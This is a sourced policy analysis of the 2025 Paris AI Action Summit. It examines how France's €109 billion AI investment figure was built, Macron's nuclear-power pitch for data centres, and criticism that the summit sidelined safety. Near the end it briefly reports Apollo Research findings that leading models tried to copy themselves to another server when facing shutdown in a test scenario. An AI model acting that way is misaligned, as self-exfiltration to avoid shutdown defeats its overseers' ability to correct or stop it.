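# How Macron's government presented the Paris AI Action Summit around €109 billion of investment

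## How the €109 billion was assembled and announced

France hosted the AI Action Summit, an intergovernmental meeting, at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The series began with Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, which dealt with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and continued in Seoul in 2024. On the eve of the Paris meeting, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France.

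The French organisers replaced "Safety" with "Action" in the summit's name and widened the agenda. At a hearing on 5 February, Bruno Fuchs, chairman of the foreign affairs committee, listed five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance (Assemblée nationale, 2025, *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères*). Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, told the deputies that the summit also had a clear economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI.

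Two events of the previous month formed the background to that hearing. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, had announced Stargate, a US data-centre venture worth up to $500 billion over four years. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had released a model that seemed to match American ones at far lower cost. Christelle D'Intorni, a deputy of the right-wing UDR group, asked whether France could hope to attract money on Stargate's scale. Bouverot answered that France could find part of the investment at home but that Europe had to pool its forces, a much less bold answer than the one Macron gave four days later.

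Most of the money on both sides of the Atlantic was for data centres. An AI data centre is a building full of specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the equipment that powers and cools them. Developers give its size in gigawatts (GW) of power because the electricity a site can draw limits how many chips it can run. One gigawatt drawn all year is 8.76 terawatt-hours. The new nuclear reactor at Flamanville in Normandy has a capacity of 1.6 GW, according to *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA*, a dossier from the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle (2025), a committee of French ministers. Ifri (2025), a French foreign-policy institute, expected Stargate and the French pledges to lead to data centres of up to 5 GW.

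Since January 2018, Macron has invited foreign executives every year to Choose France, a conference where companies present their investment plans for the country. In its press kit *8e édition du Sommet Choose France*, the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs (2025) counted 178 announcements worth €46.9 billion from 2018 to 2024. The €109 billion announced in February was more than twice that total.

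### Five days in February

The ministers' dossier came out on Thursday 6 February. It offered investors 35 sites for data centres and referred them to announcements the president would make at the summit. That evening Macron received the president of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, at the Élysée, and the two watched their officials sign a framework agreement on AI, centred on a campus in France with up to 1 GW of capacity. Data Center Dynamics reported in *France and UAE to invest billions into 1GW European AI data center* that the partners had not yet chosen a location.

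Press reports disagree about the currency. The New Arab (2025), in *France, UAE agree to develop 1 gigawatt AI data centre*, gave the value as $30 to $50 billion and attributed this to the French presidency. But This is Beirut (2025), in *UAE to Invest Up to 50 Billion Euros in France*, carried the presidency's own words, "in the order of magnitude of 30 to 50 billion euros", and the French foreign ministry's press kit of May 2025 also has up to €50 billion. So the figure is in euros. (Little hangs on it. At that week's exchange rate the two versions differ by about €1.5 billion at the top of the range.)

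A more important difference is that the Emirati account, unlike the French one, gives no sum of money. *UAE, French Presidents discuss bilateral ties in Paris* (2025), published the next day on the Emirati president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, describes the agreement as "targeting investment in a 1GW AI Campus in France" and the two leaders as committed to "exploring collaboration on projects and investments". The range of €30 to €50 billion therefore came from the Élysée, and it looks very much like the going price of a gigawatt of AI computing. In *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI*, the Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a Paris think tank, priced 5 to 6 GW at €200 to €250 billion, or about €40 billion per gigawatt, the middle of the Élysée's range.

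French pledges followed on Friday 7 February. Alexandre Piquard (2025) reported in the Le Monde article *IA : avec l'annonce de « 109 milliards d'euros d'investissements » privés* that €3 billion would come from Iliad, the telecoms group founded by Xavier Niel, including €2.5 billion for its data centres. The same day, Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, promised €10 billion by 2029 for AI companies and their use of the technology.

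Next, on the evening of Saturday 8 February, the weekly La Tribune Dimanche revealed that the Canadian asset manager Brookfield would invest €20 billion in France by 2030. The plan included a very large data centre at Cambrai, in the north, along with data-transfer infrastructure, storage chips and renewable energy. Bloomberg, in *Brookfield to Spend €20 Billion on France's AI Infrastructure*, put the share for data centres at about €15 billion. When Brookfield named its sites in May, the foreign ministry put Cambrai alone at more than €10 billion and mentioned two further locations in the north, so the €15 billion should not be read as the cost of the Cambrai site.

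On Sunday 9 February, in an interview on the television channel France 2, Macron announced a total of €109 billion of investment in artificial intelligence "in the coming years". He called this France's equivalent of what the United States had announced with Stargate. He stressed that the investors were not all foreign, and named Orange, Thales and Iliad. Mistral AI, the best-known French developer of AI models, announced its own data centre in the Essonne, south of Paris, at a cost of "several billion euros".

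The next evening, closing the summit's first day, Macron repeated the figure to investors and heads of government. According to the official transcript, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he said the summit had "confirmed" €109 billion in private investment, foreign and French.

### The parts and the sum

No itemised official breakdown of the €109 billion is known, though one may exist. The closest available is a partial list that Gabriel Stargardter of Reuters compiled on 10 February from information provided by the Élysée and the companies. In the table, "yes" means Reuters presented the investor's pledge as part of the total.

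| Investor | Amount | First announced | Type of commitment | Did the Élysée count it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE (MGX and partners) | €30–50 billion | 6 February 2025 | Framework agreement between governments | Yes |
| Brookfield | €20 billion by 2030 | 8 February 2025 | Company plan | Yes |
| Fluidstack (AI cloud company) | €10 billion, first phase | By 10 February 2025 | Memorandum of understanding with the French government | Yes |
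| Bpifrance | €10 billion by 2029 | 7 February 2025 | Programme of a public bank | Not known |
| Digital Realty (data-centre owner) | Up to €6 billion | By 10 February 2025 | Company plan | Yes |
| Amazon | €6 billion by 2031 | May 2024, for €1.2 billion of it | Company pledge | Yes, but how much is unclear |
| Apollo (asset manager) | $5 billion (about €4.8 billion) | By 10 February 2025 | Funding for AI-related energy, first tranche provided | Yes |
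| Iliad | €3 billion | 7 February 2025 | Company plan | Not known; Macron named the company |
| Equinix (data-centre operator) | €630 million | May 2024 | Company plan over five years | Yes |
| Mistral AI | "Several billion" | By 9 February 2025 | Company plan | Yes, but how much is unclear |
| Orange, Thales | No figure known | 9 February 2025 | Not known | Not known; Macron named the companies |

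Any sum of these lines is a reconstruction. The "yes" lines that carry an amount, each at its highest value, add up to €97.5 billion, which leaves €11.5 billion for Mistral and anything else Reuters did not list. Adding the €13 billion from Iliad and Bpifrance brings the sum to €110.5 billion, slightly too high even without Mistral. But if the Élysée counted only the €1.2 billion that Amazon had pledged in 2024, that sum drops to €105.7 billion, which leaves room for Mistral. Several different combinations come close to €109 billion, so arithmetic cannot establish whether the total includes Bpifrance's money.

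Much of the €109 billion depends on Emirati financing. Firstpost (2025), in *President Macron reveals private sector investment of 109 billion euros*, cited Macron's administration for a total that included Emirati financing which "might total 50 billion euros". If the Élysée used the top of its €30–50 billion range, the UAE accounts for 46% of the €109 billion. Using the bottom instead would reduce the total to €89 billion and the Emirati share to 34%. The €20 billion difference is as large as the entire Brookfield pledge.

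The Élysée may have counted the UAE at €30 billion. All the amounts in the table, including Bpifrance and Iliad, would then add up to €90.5 billion, and Mistral and unnamed companies would have to supply the other €18.5 billion. This is possible because the Reuters list was partial, but the total is much easier to reach with the higher figure for the UAE.

### Private, confirmed and new

Macron described the whole €109 billion as private. The description fits Brookfield, Amazon and Digital Realty, but it is questionable for MGX, which is backed by the Abu Dhabi government, according to Data Center Dynamics. The Observatoire des multinationales, a French group that investigates large companies, calls MGX a sovereign wealth fund in *MGX, the shady Emirati fund behind France's flagship sovereign data center*. MGX's pledge also came through an agreement that two French ministers signed with an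 Emirati official.

Macron's description can be accurate in a looser sense, since French listeners may well have taken "private" to mean that the money would not come out of the French budget. Emirati money fits that definition whoever owns the fund. The Élysée also spoke of a consortium of French and Emirati "champions", so part of the €30 to €50 billion may come from ordinary companies. Bpifrance's money does not fit even the looser definition, because Bpifrance is the French state's own investment bank. If the Élysée counted Bpifrance in the total, Macron's description is wrong for up to €10 billion; otherwise it is loosely accurate.

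Macron's claim that the investments were "confirmed" is harder to defend. In the French part of the speech he said that they "are confirmed", but a few minutes later, in English, he said that they "will be confirmed", today and tomorrow. The UAE had signed a framework agreement and Fluidstack a memorandum of understanding. Such documents set out planned cooperation and usually don't oblige anyone to spend a given sum. Sifted, a publication on European start-ups, reported that the partners would not announce the first tranche of Emirati investment until May, at the Choose France conference. In the press kit for that conference, the French foreign ministry described the €109 billion as "intentions d'investissement" (investment intentions) by private companies.

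The ministry's term is the accurate one. "Confirmed" can mean at most that the investors had publicly backed their plans, which was true of those that had issued their own announcements. Some of the money was more firmly committed. Equinix, for instance, was about to open a data centre at Meudon, outside Paris, under a €750 million plan it had announced in 2022.

Which brings up the question of how much of the €109 billion was new. Amazon had pledged its €1.2 billion at Choose France in May 2024, nine months before the summit. Equinix had announced its €630 million on the same occasion. (Reuters described the €630 million as part of the €750 million plan. The ministers' dossier treats them as separate plans, two years apart.)

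The foreign ministry wrote that the €109 billion came on top of €7 billion for AI and data centres from Choose France 2024. The ministers' dossier breaks down that €7 billion: €4 billion from Microsoft, €1.2 billion from Amazon, €1 billion from the data-centre company Telehouse and €630 million from Equinix, which makes €6.8 billion. Yet Reuters also listed Amazon's and Equinix's 2024 pledges as part of the €109 billion. Either Reuters listed pledges that the Élysée had not included, or the government counted them twice. The Élysée might have avoided counting Amazon's pledge twice by including only the rest of its €6 billion, but Equinix's entry is harder to explain.

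The possible overlap is about €1.8 billion, less than 2% of the total, so it casts doubt on the bookkeeping but not on the order of magnitude. The large items, from the UAE, Brookfield and Fluidstack, seem to have been new that week.

### The comparison with Stargate

On television Macron called the French sum the equivalent of Stargate. In the speech of 10 February he said it was "exactly the same if we compare France to the US, as a market". He did not say how he measured the size of each market. The European Correspondent (2025), in *Artificial intelligence's new eldorado*, took him to mean relative to GDP, but comparing by population is just as reasonable and gives a different answer.

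Le Monde converted Stargate's $500 billion to €485 billion, which makes the French total 22.5% of the American one. France has roughly 68 million inhabitants and the United States roughly 340 million, so the French pledges came to about €1,600 per inhabitant and Stargate to about €1,430. If the UAE's pledge is counted at €30 billion, the French figure falls to about €1,310. Macron's claim is fair on this measure, since the French figure is within about a tenth of the American one in both cases.

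Relative to GDP, Macron undersold the investment. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques puts the French economy at about 10% of the American one, so a proportionate French Stargate would have cost €48.5 billion. The €109 billion was more than twice that, and even the lower total of €89 billion was 1.8 times as much. At its top value, the Emirati campus alone would have matched the French equivalent of Stargate.

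The comparison with Stargate is less favourable to France when the timescales are included. Stargate's backers said they would invest over four years, which is about €121 billion a year. Macron gave no end date, while Brookfield's plan ran to 2030 and Amazon's to 2031. If the French money arrived evenly over the six years from 2025 to 2030, it would come to €18 billion a year, or 15% of Stargate's yearly rate. That would still be more than Stargate relative to GDP, but about a quarter less per inhabitant.

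The two sums are not directly comparable. Stargate was one venture with four named partners, while the French total combined plans by largely unconnected companies, some of them competitors, with different timelines and degrees of commitment. Readers could easily miss this difference. SiliconANGLE (2025), in *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem*, wrote of an "investment initiative" and of the billions "allocated" to it, as if there were a single fund.

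Macron's comparison with Stargate was fair in that both figures were pledges backed partly by MGX. But the €109 billion was the total investors had promised France, whereas Stargate's $500 billion left out the many data centres that American companies were building outside it. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques came closer to a like-for-like comparison. It estimated that France would need 5 to 6 GW by 2028 to have a tenth of all American AI computing capacity, in line with the size of its economy. This would cost €200 to €250 billion, about twice the €109 billion pledged.

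## The "plug, baby, plug" speech and the offer of nuclear power

Computing capacity on that scale also needs electricity, which was the advantage Macron stressed most at the Grand Palais on 10 February. He told the investors that data centres need chips, land and energy. He could promise only new partnerships with American and Asian manufacturers for chips, but he called France "unique" on energy, saying its power was low-carbon, available and "pilotable", a French term for power stations that can raise or lower output on demand.

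Macron argued that nuclear reactors supply most French electricity, making it low-carbon and independent of the weather. He said France produced more than it used and had exported "90 TeraWatt" the year before, so data centres could use the surplus without taking power from French companies and households. The 35 sites in the ministers' dossier were available for the data centres.

Three weeks before Macron's speech, Donald Trump had promised in his inaugural address that America would "drill, baby, drill" for oil and gas. Macron mentioned "a good friend" across the ocean who said this, and replied that France had no need to drill, saying "it's just 'plug, baby, plug'." He added, "you can plug, it's ready." The French reactors were already running, so the slogan was about time as well as climate.

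He admitted, though, that Europe was "most of the time too slow", and said that investors had told him so again that day. He proposed what he called the Notre-Dame approach. The cathedral burned in April 2019 and reopened in December 2024, after Macron set a five-year deadline for rebuilding it. Data centres would likewise get a fixed timetable, simpler procedures and one person in charge.

### The figures in the speech

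RTE, which operates France's high-voltage grid, reviews the country's electricity system every year. The table compares Macron's figures with those in RTE's *2024 Electricity Review* (2025) and *Bilan électrique 2025* (2026). The nuclear share for 2025 comes from *BE 2025*, the online edition of the second review.

| | Macron, February 2025 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear share of electricity produced | "More than 75%" | 67.1% | 68.1% |
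| Low-carbon share (nuclear and renewables) | No figure | 95% | 95.2% |
| Exports minus imports | "90 TeraWatt" | 89.0 TWh | 92.3 TWh |
| The same, as average power | No figure | 10.1 GW | 10.5 GW |

Macron's nuclear figure was about eight points too high. He may have used an old figure, since nuclear power's share of generation has ranged from 63% to 77% over the past ten years. He may also have been thinking of consumption, since nuclear output in 2024 equalled about 80% of the electricity France used. The mistake barely weakens his argument, because hydropower, wind and solar bring the low-carbon share of generation to 95%.

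Macron was right that French reactors can adjust their output. Most countries run their nuclear plants at a constant level, but RTE explains that French engineers designed theirs from the start to follow demand. In 2025 such adjustments reduced output by about 30 TWh, some of it because there were no buyers at a worthwhile price. New data centres could use part of that, which supports Macron's case, though he didn't mention it.

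Macron gave the correct figure for France's annual electricity exports, 90, but said terawatts when he meant terawatt-hours. A terawatt measures power at a given moment, whereas a year's exports are an amount of energy. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, 90 terawatt-hours (90,000 gigawatt-hours) is an average of about 10.3 GW, enough to run ten 1 GW campuses at full power all year.

As a yearly total, the surplus was large enough to power all the computing investors were likely to build in France this decade. The 5 to 6 GW that the Groupe d'études géopolitiques thought France needed by 2028 would use 44 to 53 TWh a year, a little over half the surplus. A single 1 GW campus would use 8.8 TWh, more than twice the 3.8 TWh that RTE recorded in 2024 for all data centres on dedicated sites.

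### What the yearly average hides

France's net electricity exports vary by season. Many French homes have electric heating, so demand rises in cold weather. Consumption averaged about 51 GW in 2025 but peaked at 88 GW. In 2024, net exports averaged 6.3 TWh a month from January to April and in December, compared with 8.2 TWh in the other months, according to RTE. That works out at 8.6 GW in the colder months and 11.2 GW in the warmer ones.

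Even in winter, France usually had power to spare, and it was a net exporter 98% of the time in 2024. But that figure counts any hour of net exports, however small. If France were exporting only 2 GW on a cold evening, ten new campuses would turn it into an importer. Data centres could avoid much of this problem by agreeing to use less power when supply is tightest.

A year of low nuclear output is a bigger worry than evenings when supply is tight. In 2022 the discovery of corrosion cracks, on top of maintenance delayed by the pandemic, shut down almost 65% of the nuclear fleet at one point, and France became a net importer of electricity for the first time since 1980. Nuclear output that year was 83 TWh lower than in 2024, a gap almost as large as the entire 2024 surplus. RTE believes the operator now understands the corrosion and has it under control. Its central forecast to 2030 is 360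 to 365 TWh of nuclear output a year. That is about 10 TWh below the 2025 level, a drop roughly equal to the annual consumption of one large campus.

Other countries already use the surplus, too. Italy took about a third of it in 2024, followed by Germany and Belgium. A data centre in France is well placed to compete with them on price because power averaged €61 per megawatt-hour on the French spot market in 2025, compared with €101.5 in the countries that bought French exports.

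The climate benefit is harder to defend. RTE estimates that the 2025 exports avoided 27 million tonnes of emissions, measured as CO2, in neighbouring countries, or about 290 grams per kilowatt-hour. If a 1 GW campus used power that would otherwise have been exported, and the neighbours replaced it with power that emitted 290 grams per kilowatt-hour, their emissions would rise by about 2.6 million tonnes a year. At the French average of 19.6 grams per kilowatt-hour, the campus itself would account for only 0.17 million tonnes.

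A data centre in Germany or Italy would also increase output from fossil-fuel plants, so France seems no worse a place to build one. But this also means that France's advantage over its neighbours is much smaller than the average carbon intensity of its electricity implies, at least while gas and coal plants meet the extra demand.

Other French users may want the same electricity. Fossil fuels still supplied 56% of the energy France consumed in 2024, and the country's climate plans depend on moving cars, heating and factories to electricity. By the end of November 2025, hydrogen and industrial projects held rights to draw 16 GW from the high-voltage grid, and data centres held another 14 GW. Gains in efficiency may not ease the competition much. The Shift Project (2026), a French think tank on climate and energy, argued in a slide presentation that they were too small to keep up with the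 "hyper-growth" of data centres.

The government's best answer comes from RTE's figures. Consumption in 2025 was still about 6% below its average for 2014 to 2019, and many of the industrial projects with grid rights were slow to start. RTE wants the surplus to replace fossil fuels, but it counts data centres among the projects that could use it. The two uses hardly compete for now, but they will if electrification speeds up in the 2030s, when the data centres will already be established customers.

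### Connecting to the grid

Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency, raised the most immediate objection at the summit. He told the leaders on 11 February that a data centre takes less than a year to build but its transmission lines take about five. Crellin and Howcroft's *Connection challenge could hamper nuclear powered France's bid as AI hub* also quotes Anj Midha of the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who thought the United States was far ahead of Europe in how quickly it issues permits and builds.

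The state-owned utility EDF, which runs the French reactors, had given a similar warning. In November 2024 it said it was discussing 1 GW data centres with three companies, but that these could take years because of the cost of new high-voltage lines and the public consultation they require. Macron's Notre-Dame approach was meant to address such delays. But even with a president's backing, rebuilding the cathedral took more than five years, about as long as the power line Birol had described.

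On 10 February, EDF offered four industrial sites on its own land, with grid connections in place and about 2 GW of available power between them. EDF said this would shorten projects "by several years", and it was looking for two more sites by 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity*.

These sites are valuable for their grid connections, and a site can have a good one without being next to a reactor. EDF later offered a site at Montereau, south-east of Paris, that is a former thermal power plant. "You can plug, it's ready" fairly described land like this. But EDF's four sites came to 2 GW, a fifth of the average surplus, and a data centre could use the rest only once it had its own grid connection.

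### Fluidstack's gigawatt

The summit's most prominent nuclear-powered project came from Fluidstack, a UK-based company that rents out computing power for AI. It signed a memorandum of understanding with France's economy minister, Eric Lombard, and its industry and energy minister, Marc Ferracci. Fluidstack announced a supercomputer of up to 1 GW that could expand further by 2028. The first phase would cost €10 billion, open in 2026 and eventually hold close to 500,000 AI chips. RTE was to provide a fast grid connection.

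At the Groupe d'études géopolitiques's price of about €40 billion per gigawatt, the €10 billion would have paid for only 250 megawatts of the full gigawatt, the same capacity that TechRadar's *France set to pledge one gigawatt of nuclear power for AI* gave for the end of 2026. The figure of 500,000 chips seems too high for a phase of that size, because each chip would have 500 watts, less than the 700 watts that Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can draw. Either the first phase was to grow well past 250 megawatts or the 500,000 chips belong to the complete project.

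According to TechRadar's headline, France was pledging a gigawatt of nuclear power. insideHPC's *'Plug, Baby, Plug'* (2025) also reported that France planned "to dedicate a gigawatt" of its nuclear power to an AI project. Nover (2025), in *France's nuclear power supply to fuel AI*, went further and wrote that "1 gigawatt of dedicated nuclear power" would supply the whole €109 billion package of investments.

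There is no sign that anyone reserved nuclear output for AI at the summit. Fluidstack said in its announcement that its site would offer "up to 1 gigawatt (GW) of dedicated AI compute power", but "dedicated" there describes the computing power, not the electricity. The company would rely on France's "predominantly nuclear" supply and a connection to the national grid, where power from all sources mixes. Macron offered investors access to surplus power but set none of it aside.

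In September 2025, seven months after the summit, EDF reserved a small amount of nuclear power for the data-centre operator Data4 under a nuclear production allocation contract (EDF, 2025). Under this kind of contract, the customer pays part of the nuclear fleet's costs and receives a matching share of its actual output. Data4's share is 40 megawatts for 12 years, or 4% of a gigawatt. EDF expects it to yield about 230 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of 26 megawatts, because reactors stop for refuelling and repairs and do not always run at full power. EDF described Data4 as the first data-centre operator in France to sign such a contract, so Fluidstack cannot have had one in February.

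### The argument returns in March 2026

Macron made the same case on 10 March 2026 at the second Nuclear Energy Summit, which France organised with the International Atomic Energy Agency at Boulogne-Billancourt, just outside Paris. He said France had exported 90 terawatt-hours of decarbonised electricity the previous year and that its nuclear plants gave it "the ability to open data centres", according to Reuters' *France to harness nuclear power for AI data centre, says Macron* (2026). This time he used the right unit but slightly understated the amount. The summit's press kit, France Diplomatie's *Deuxième sommet sur l'énergie nucléaire* (2026), gave the nuclear share as "more than 65%", a safer figure than his 75%.

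In February 2025 spare nuclear power had been a reason to build data centres in France. In his later editorial for the press kit, Macron also listed the rise of AI among the reasons for renewed interest in nuclear power. The government hoped to make a final investment decision on six new large reactors by the end of 2026, and the finance minister, Roland Lescure, had said in February that France would try to raise nuclear and renewable output by 20% over ten years. A 20% increase from 2025 would be about 104 TWh, more than the entire export surplus.

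An increase of that size would largely meet the objection about competing uses. But it would come too late for the first campuses, which have to rely on the existing reactors and whatever wind and solar capacity France adds in the meantime. In the same speech, Macron called for the "free movement" of decarbonised electricity across Europe so that it could also supply other member states, as the 90 terawatt-hours he offered to data centres already did.

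## The charge that the summit was a trade fair, and the answers to it

Macron first made this offer to data centres at a meeting of governments, but several journalists thought it looked like a different kind of event. On Sunday 9 February 2025, the day before the summit opened, an AFP report carried by The Japan Times said the announcements so far "could have been confused with" Choose France. Davies's Euronews article, *'Devoid of any meaning'*, compared the summit to a "tech fair", with corporate side events and a DJ to close the first day. The French newsletter Cafétech, in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, called it a vast operation to promote France and expected people to remember only the €109 billion. Before the summit, Andrea Miotti, the head of Control AI, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risks from AI, had said the organisers seemed to want "a French industry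 fair".

The charge combines three complaints: that the event looked commercial, that France used it for national gain, and that investment displaced work on safety. Each could be true without the others.

The event did look commercial. The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* lists a Business Day at Station F, a large Paris start-up centre, on 11 February, while the leaders met at the Grand Palais. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) likened it to TechCrunch Disrupt, an American start-up conference. Thousands of people took part, compared with about 1,500 guests at the Grand Palais, according to Pillaudin, a French arts journalist. The French government's press release *France 2030 & IA* (2025) also announced demonstration stands and pitches across both venues.

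A summit can have exhibition stands and still do serious work. Companies build most of the technology, and they had taken part in the Seoul summit, where they presented safety plans. In Paris, Christy Hoffman of the union federation UNI Global Union warned that AI could displace many millions of workers within five years. Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, told Axios that "the right conversations are happening", even if the official results brought no tangible progress.

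The French government hardly denied using the summit for national gain. One of Macron's advisers called the Emirati deal "proof of France's attractiveness", according to Kritik Bakış's *The 15 days that upended Macron's vision for European AI* (2025). Business France, the state agency that seeks foreign investors, gave its account of the summit, *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, the subtitle "France, land of AI". In May the French foreign ministry wrote that the summit had strengthened the world's commitment to AI in the public interest and shown off French and European strengths.

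Outside observers disagreed about whether the summit's promotional side was a fault. Critics in GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez faire* thought it undermined wider European efforts, and the article quoted a description of the summit as "a self-promotion campaign by France". RAND's *At the Paris AI Summit, Europe Charts Its Course* (2025) described the summit more favourably, as a showcase for Europe as an "innovation laboratory". Any host gets some publicity from a summit, so this complaint matters mainly if the publicity took away from other work.

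In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the summit had "excised" discussions of risk rather than just deprioritised them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of AI, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, both called the summit a missed opportunity.

The February pledges cannot have caused this, though. In July 2024, seven months before the Emirati deal, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, wrote that France had already "deprioritized" the extreme risks discussed at Bletchley Park. A general wish to attract investment may still have played a part, since Macron had been courting foreign companies for years. Other governments had the same wish. OpenAI executives told Axios that leaders in private meetings cared more about getting large data centres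 than about safety. (OpenAI was planning such data centres itself, so leaders had good reason to raise the subject with it.)

### Bouverot's answers

Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy, spoke openly about the summit's economic aim. At the National Assembly hearing on 5 February, the day before the Emirati agreement, she presented it alongside two public-interest projects and a diplomatic aim, a consensus on inclusive AI. Céline Calvez, a deputy from Macron's party, asked what concrete conclusion she hoped for. Bouverot replied that the summit's purpose was too broad to sum up in one point, then returned to the aim of raising the profile of France and Europe. According to the Assembly's record, she also called the summit an occasion to promote French companies and their products. Benoît Tabaka, who runs public policy for Google France, sat on the panel with her.

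Few deputies thought the summit too commercial, though Dominique Voynet, a Green, worried about the tech giants' influence on European rules. Several feared that it would produce too little. Bruno Fuchs, the chairman, asked what remained of Bloom, a French-backed language model, after the "dazzling" announcements about it. Sophia Chikirou, of the left-wing LFI, asked what had become of the 25 recommendations in a report Bouverot had co-written a year earlier, which called for €5 billion over five years. When she asked a second time, Bouverot said the government had taken up some of them and that she hoped for more at the summit and afterwards.

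Guillaume Bigot, of the far-right RN, apparently dismissed the summit as mere chat, though the phrase "simple causerie" appears in the record only in the reply to him. Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser, replied that France wanted both to contribute to existing international bodies and to create new forms of discussion. For deputies who expected only talk, €109 billion was a more convincing result than a declaration, which may be one reason Macron gave it such prominence.

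Bouverot also told the deputies that France needed more computing power but not an infinite amount, because it could concentrate on open-source tools and specific uses. She described a European "third way" of smaller models to Voynet. The agreement on the Emirati campus of up to 1 GW followed the next evening.

Her most disputed remark was about science fiction. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that she told delegates in the opening address that they could dismiss existential risk (the danger that AI might destroy or permanently disempower humanity) as science fiction. China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025), a Xinhua news agency report, quotes a milder statement: "It is high time that we move from science fiction to the real world". She was talking about applications of AI, and the sentence does not mention existential risk.

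She often used the phrase. In the press kit she wanted to "demystify" AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality", and on 5 February she told deputies that people who try AI find a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks. She was not dismissing a particular risk in either case. But in an interview shortly before the summit, she explained why the agenda left out the possibility that AI could escape human control. "There's no evidence of that risk today," she said, adding that the Bletchley summit had taken place during "a bit of a science fiction moment". Ó hÉigeartaigh's reading therefore goes beyond the sentence on record but fits what she had said elsewhere.

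"No evidence" was too strong even then. In December 2024 the safety group Apollo Research had reported that leading models sometimes tried to copy themselves to another server in a fictional scenario where they faced shutdown. This was weak evidence of danger in practice, because the attempts failed and the scenario was artificial. In an article of 14 February, Bouverot (2025) did list "a loss of control" among the concerns that AI raises, alongside concentrated power, jobs and the environment.

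Others defended the change of priorities on its merits. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* called the move away from existential risk "all to the good" for now, because policymakers have limited resources and face more urgent risks. It added that protective measures would become necessary as AI approached human-level intelligence. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* argued that officials had used the term "AI safety" to discuss real problems such as cybersecurity while humouring people who feared extinction. Both arguments support dropping the Bletchley agenda, but neither justifies replacing it with a focus on investment.

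### What Macron and Chappaz said

Macron's speech on the evening of 10 February supported the critics' charge more strongly than anything Bouverot said. Macron told his audience why they had "to choose Europe and France for AI", and added, "And this is exactly what this summit is about." He left "smart regulation" and the public interest to the leaders' session the next day. But many of his listeners were investors and company heads, and he introduced the point as his key message "tonight with you".

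Later in the speech he came close to answering the charge when he said that the summit was "not just the announcement of a lot of investment in France". But he then called it a "wake-up call for our European strategy", by which he meant simpler rules, a stronger single market and more computing power, so the purpose was still economic, though for Europe as well as France.

*France's AI Action Summit*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, pointed out that Macron chose the protection of intellectual property, creativity and children to represent his European model of AI, rather than safety or fundamental rights. His editorial in the press kit had been broader, and its first priority was to build trusted AI systems, "following on from the Bletchley Park and Seoul Summits".

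At Station F on 11 February, Macron argued that Europe needs AI companies of its own if it is to have anything to regulate. If he was right, Europe needs investment for its regulation to be of much use. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, similarly told the foreign affairs committee on 18 March that France could not be content to consume or regulate AI and had to design it too. But she also said at that hearing that any company wanting to grow in Europe must follow European rules. Europe can therefore regulate American companies without having rivals to them, though it may have less influence over how they develop their models.

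The pledges were also mainly for data centres, which can serve foreign as well as French AI companies. Arnaud Le Gall, an LFI deputy, told Chappaz that €109 billion with so little room for the state was not a strategy. He also asked whether she had a guarantee that the Emirati fund would keep its French project separate from Stargate. According to the Assemblée nationale, Chappaz gave no such guarantee and replied that France should not dwell on who the funders were, because it needed the computing capacity.

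No French official seems to have responded directly to the phrase "trade fair". Chappaz came closest on 18 March, when she said that the summit, unlike its predecessors, was not titled a "Safety summit" but still made "la question de la sécurité" central. "Sécurité" can mean both safety and security. She was replying to a question about terrorists and organised crime, so her answer applies more to malicious use of AI than to the loss of control that worried Bengio.

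Chappaz could point to Inesia, a national institute for AI evaluation and security that the government had created on the eve of the summit, as evidence that it took the subject seriously. The UDR deputy Christelle D'Intorni asked what resources Inesia would have. Chappaz named no budget and explained that it pooled existing institutes to avoid the cost of a new body. Though cheap, Inesia is a real result, because its members can assess models and it belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

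The French tone changed at the next summit, in New Delhi a year later. The newsletter writer Bombourg wrote, "In Paris, Macron was selling; in New Delhi, he was governing." Bouverot said in New Delhi that AI was not the privilege of a few nations or corporations, according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026). She had emphasized inclusiveness in Paris too, so the change was mostly Macron's, and he was no longer the host.

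### The foundation, the coalition and the declaration

The government's best defence is that the summit produced more than pledges. Chappaz gave the deputies three examples: the joint declaration, Current AI and the Coalition for Sustainable AI. Current AI is a foundation with public and private backers that funds AI projects in the public interest and tools that help people build open models. It began with €400 million, about a sixth of the €2.5 billion over five years that Fuchs had mentioned at the February hearing. The €400 million was less than 0.4% of the €109 billion, but it was for uses that private investors tend to neglect.

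Müller and Spielkamp, the directors of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed Current AI even in their largely hostile account, *AI Action Summit in Paris*. But Current AI's task is to widen access to AI, which doesn't cover the risks of the most advanced models.

The Coalition for Sustainable AI brought together companies, the United Nations and the European Union to reduce the environmental impact of AI, partly by encouraging smaller models. Bouverot had already called AI's current trajectory unsustainable in her opening speech, Milmo reported in *'Engine of inequality'* (2025). The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) also mentions an observatory of AI's energy use under the International Energy Agency.

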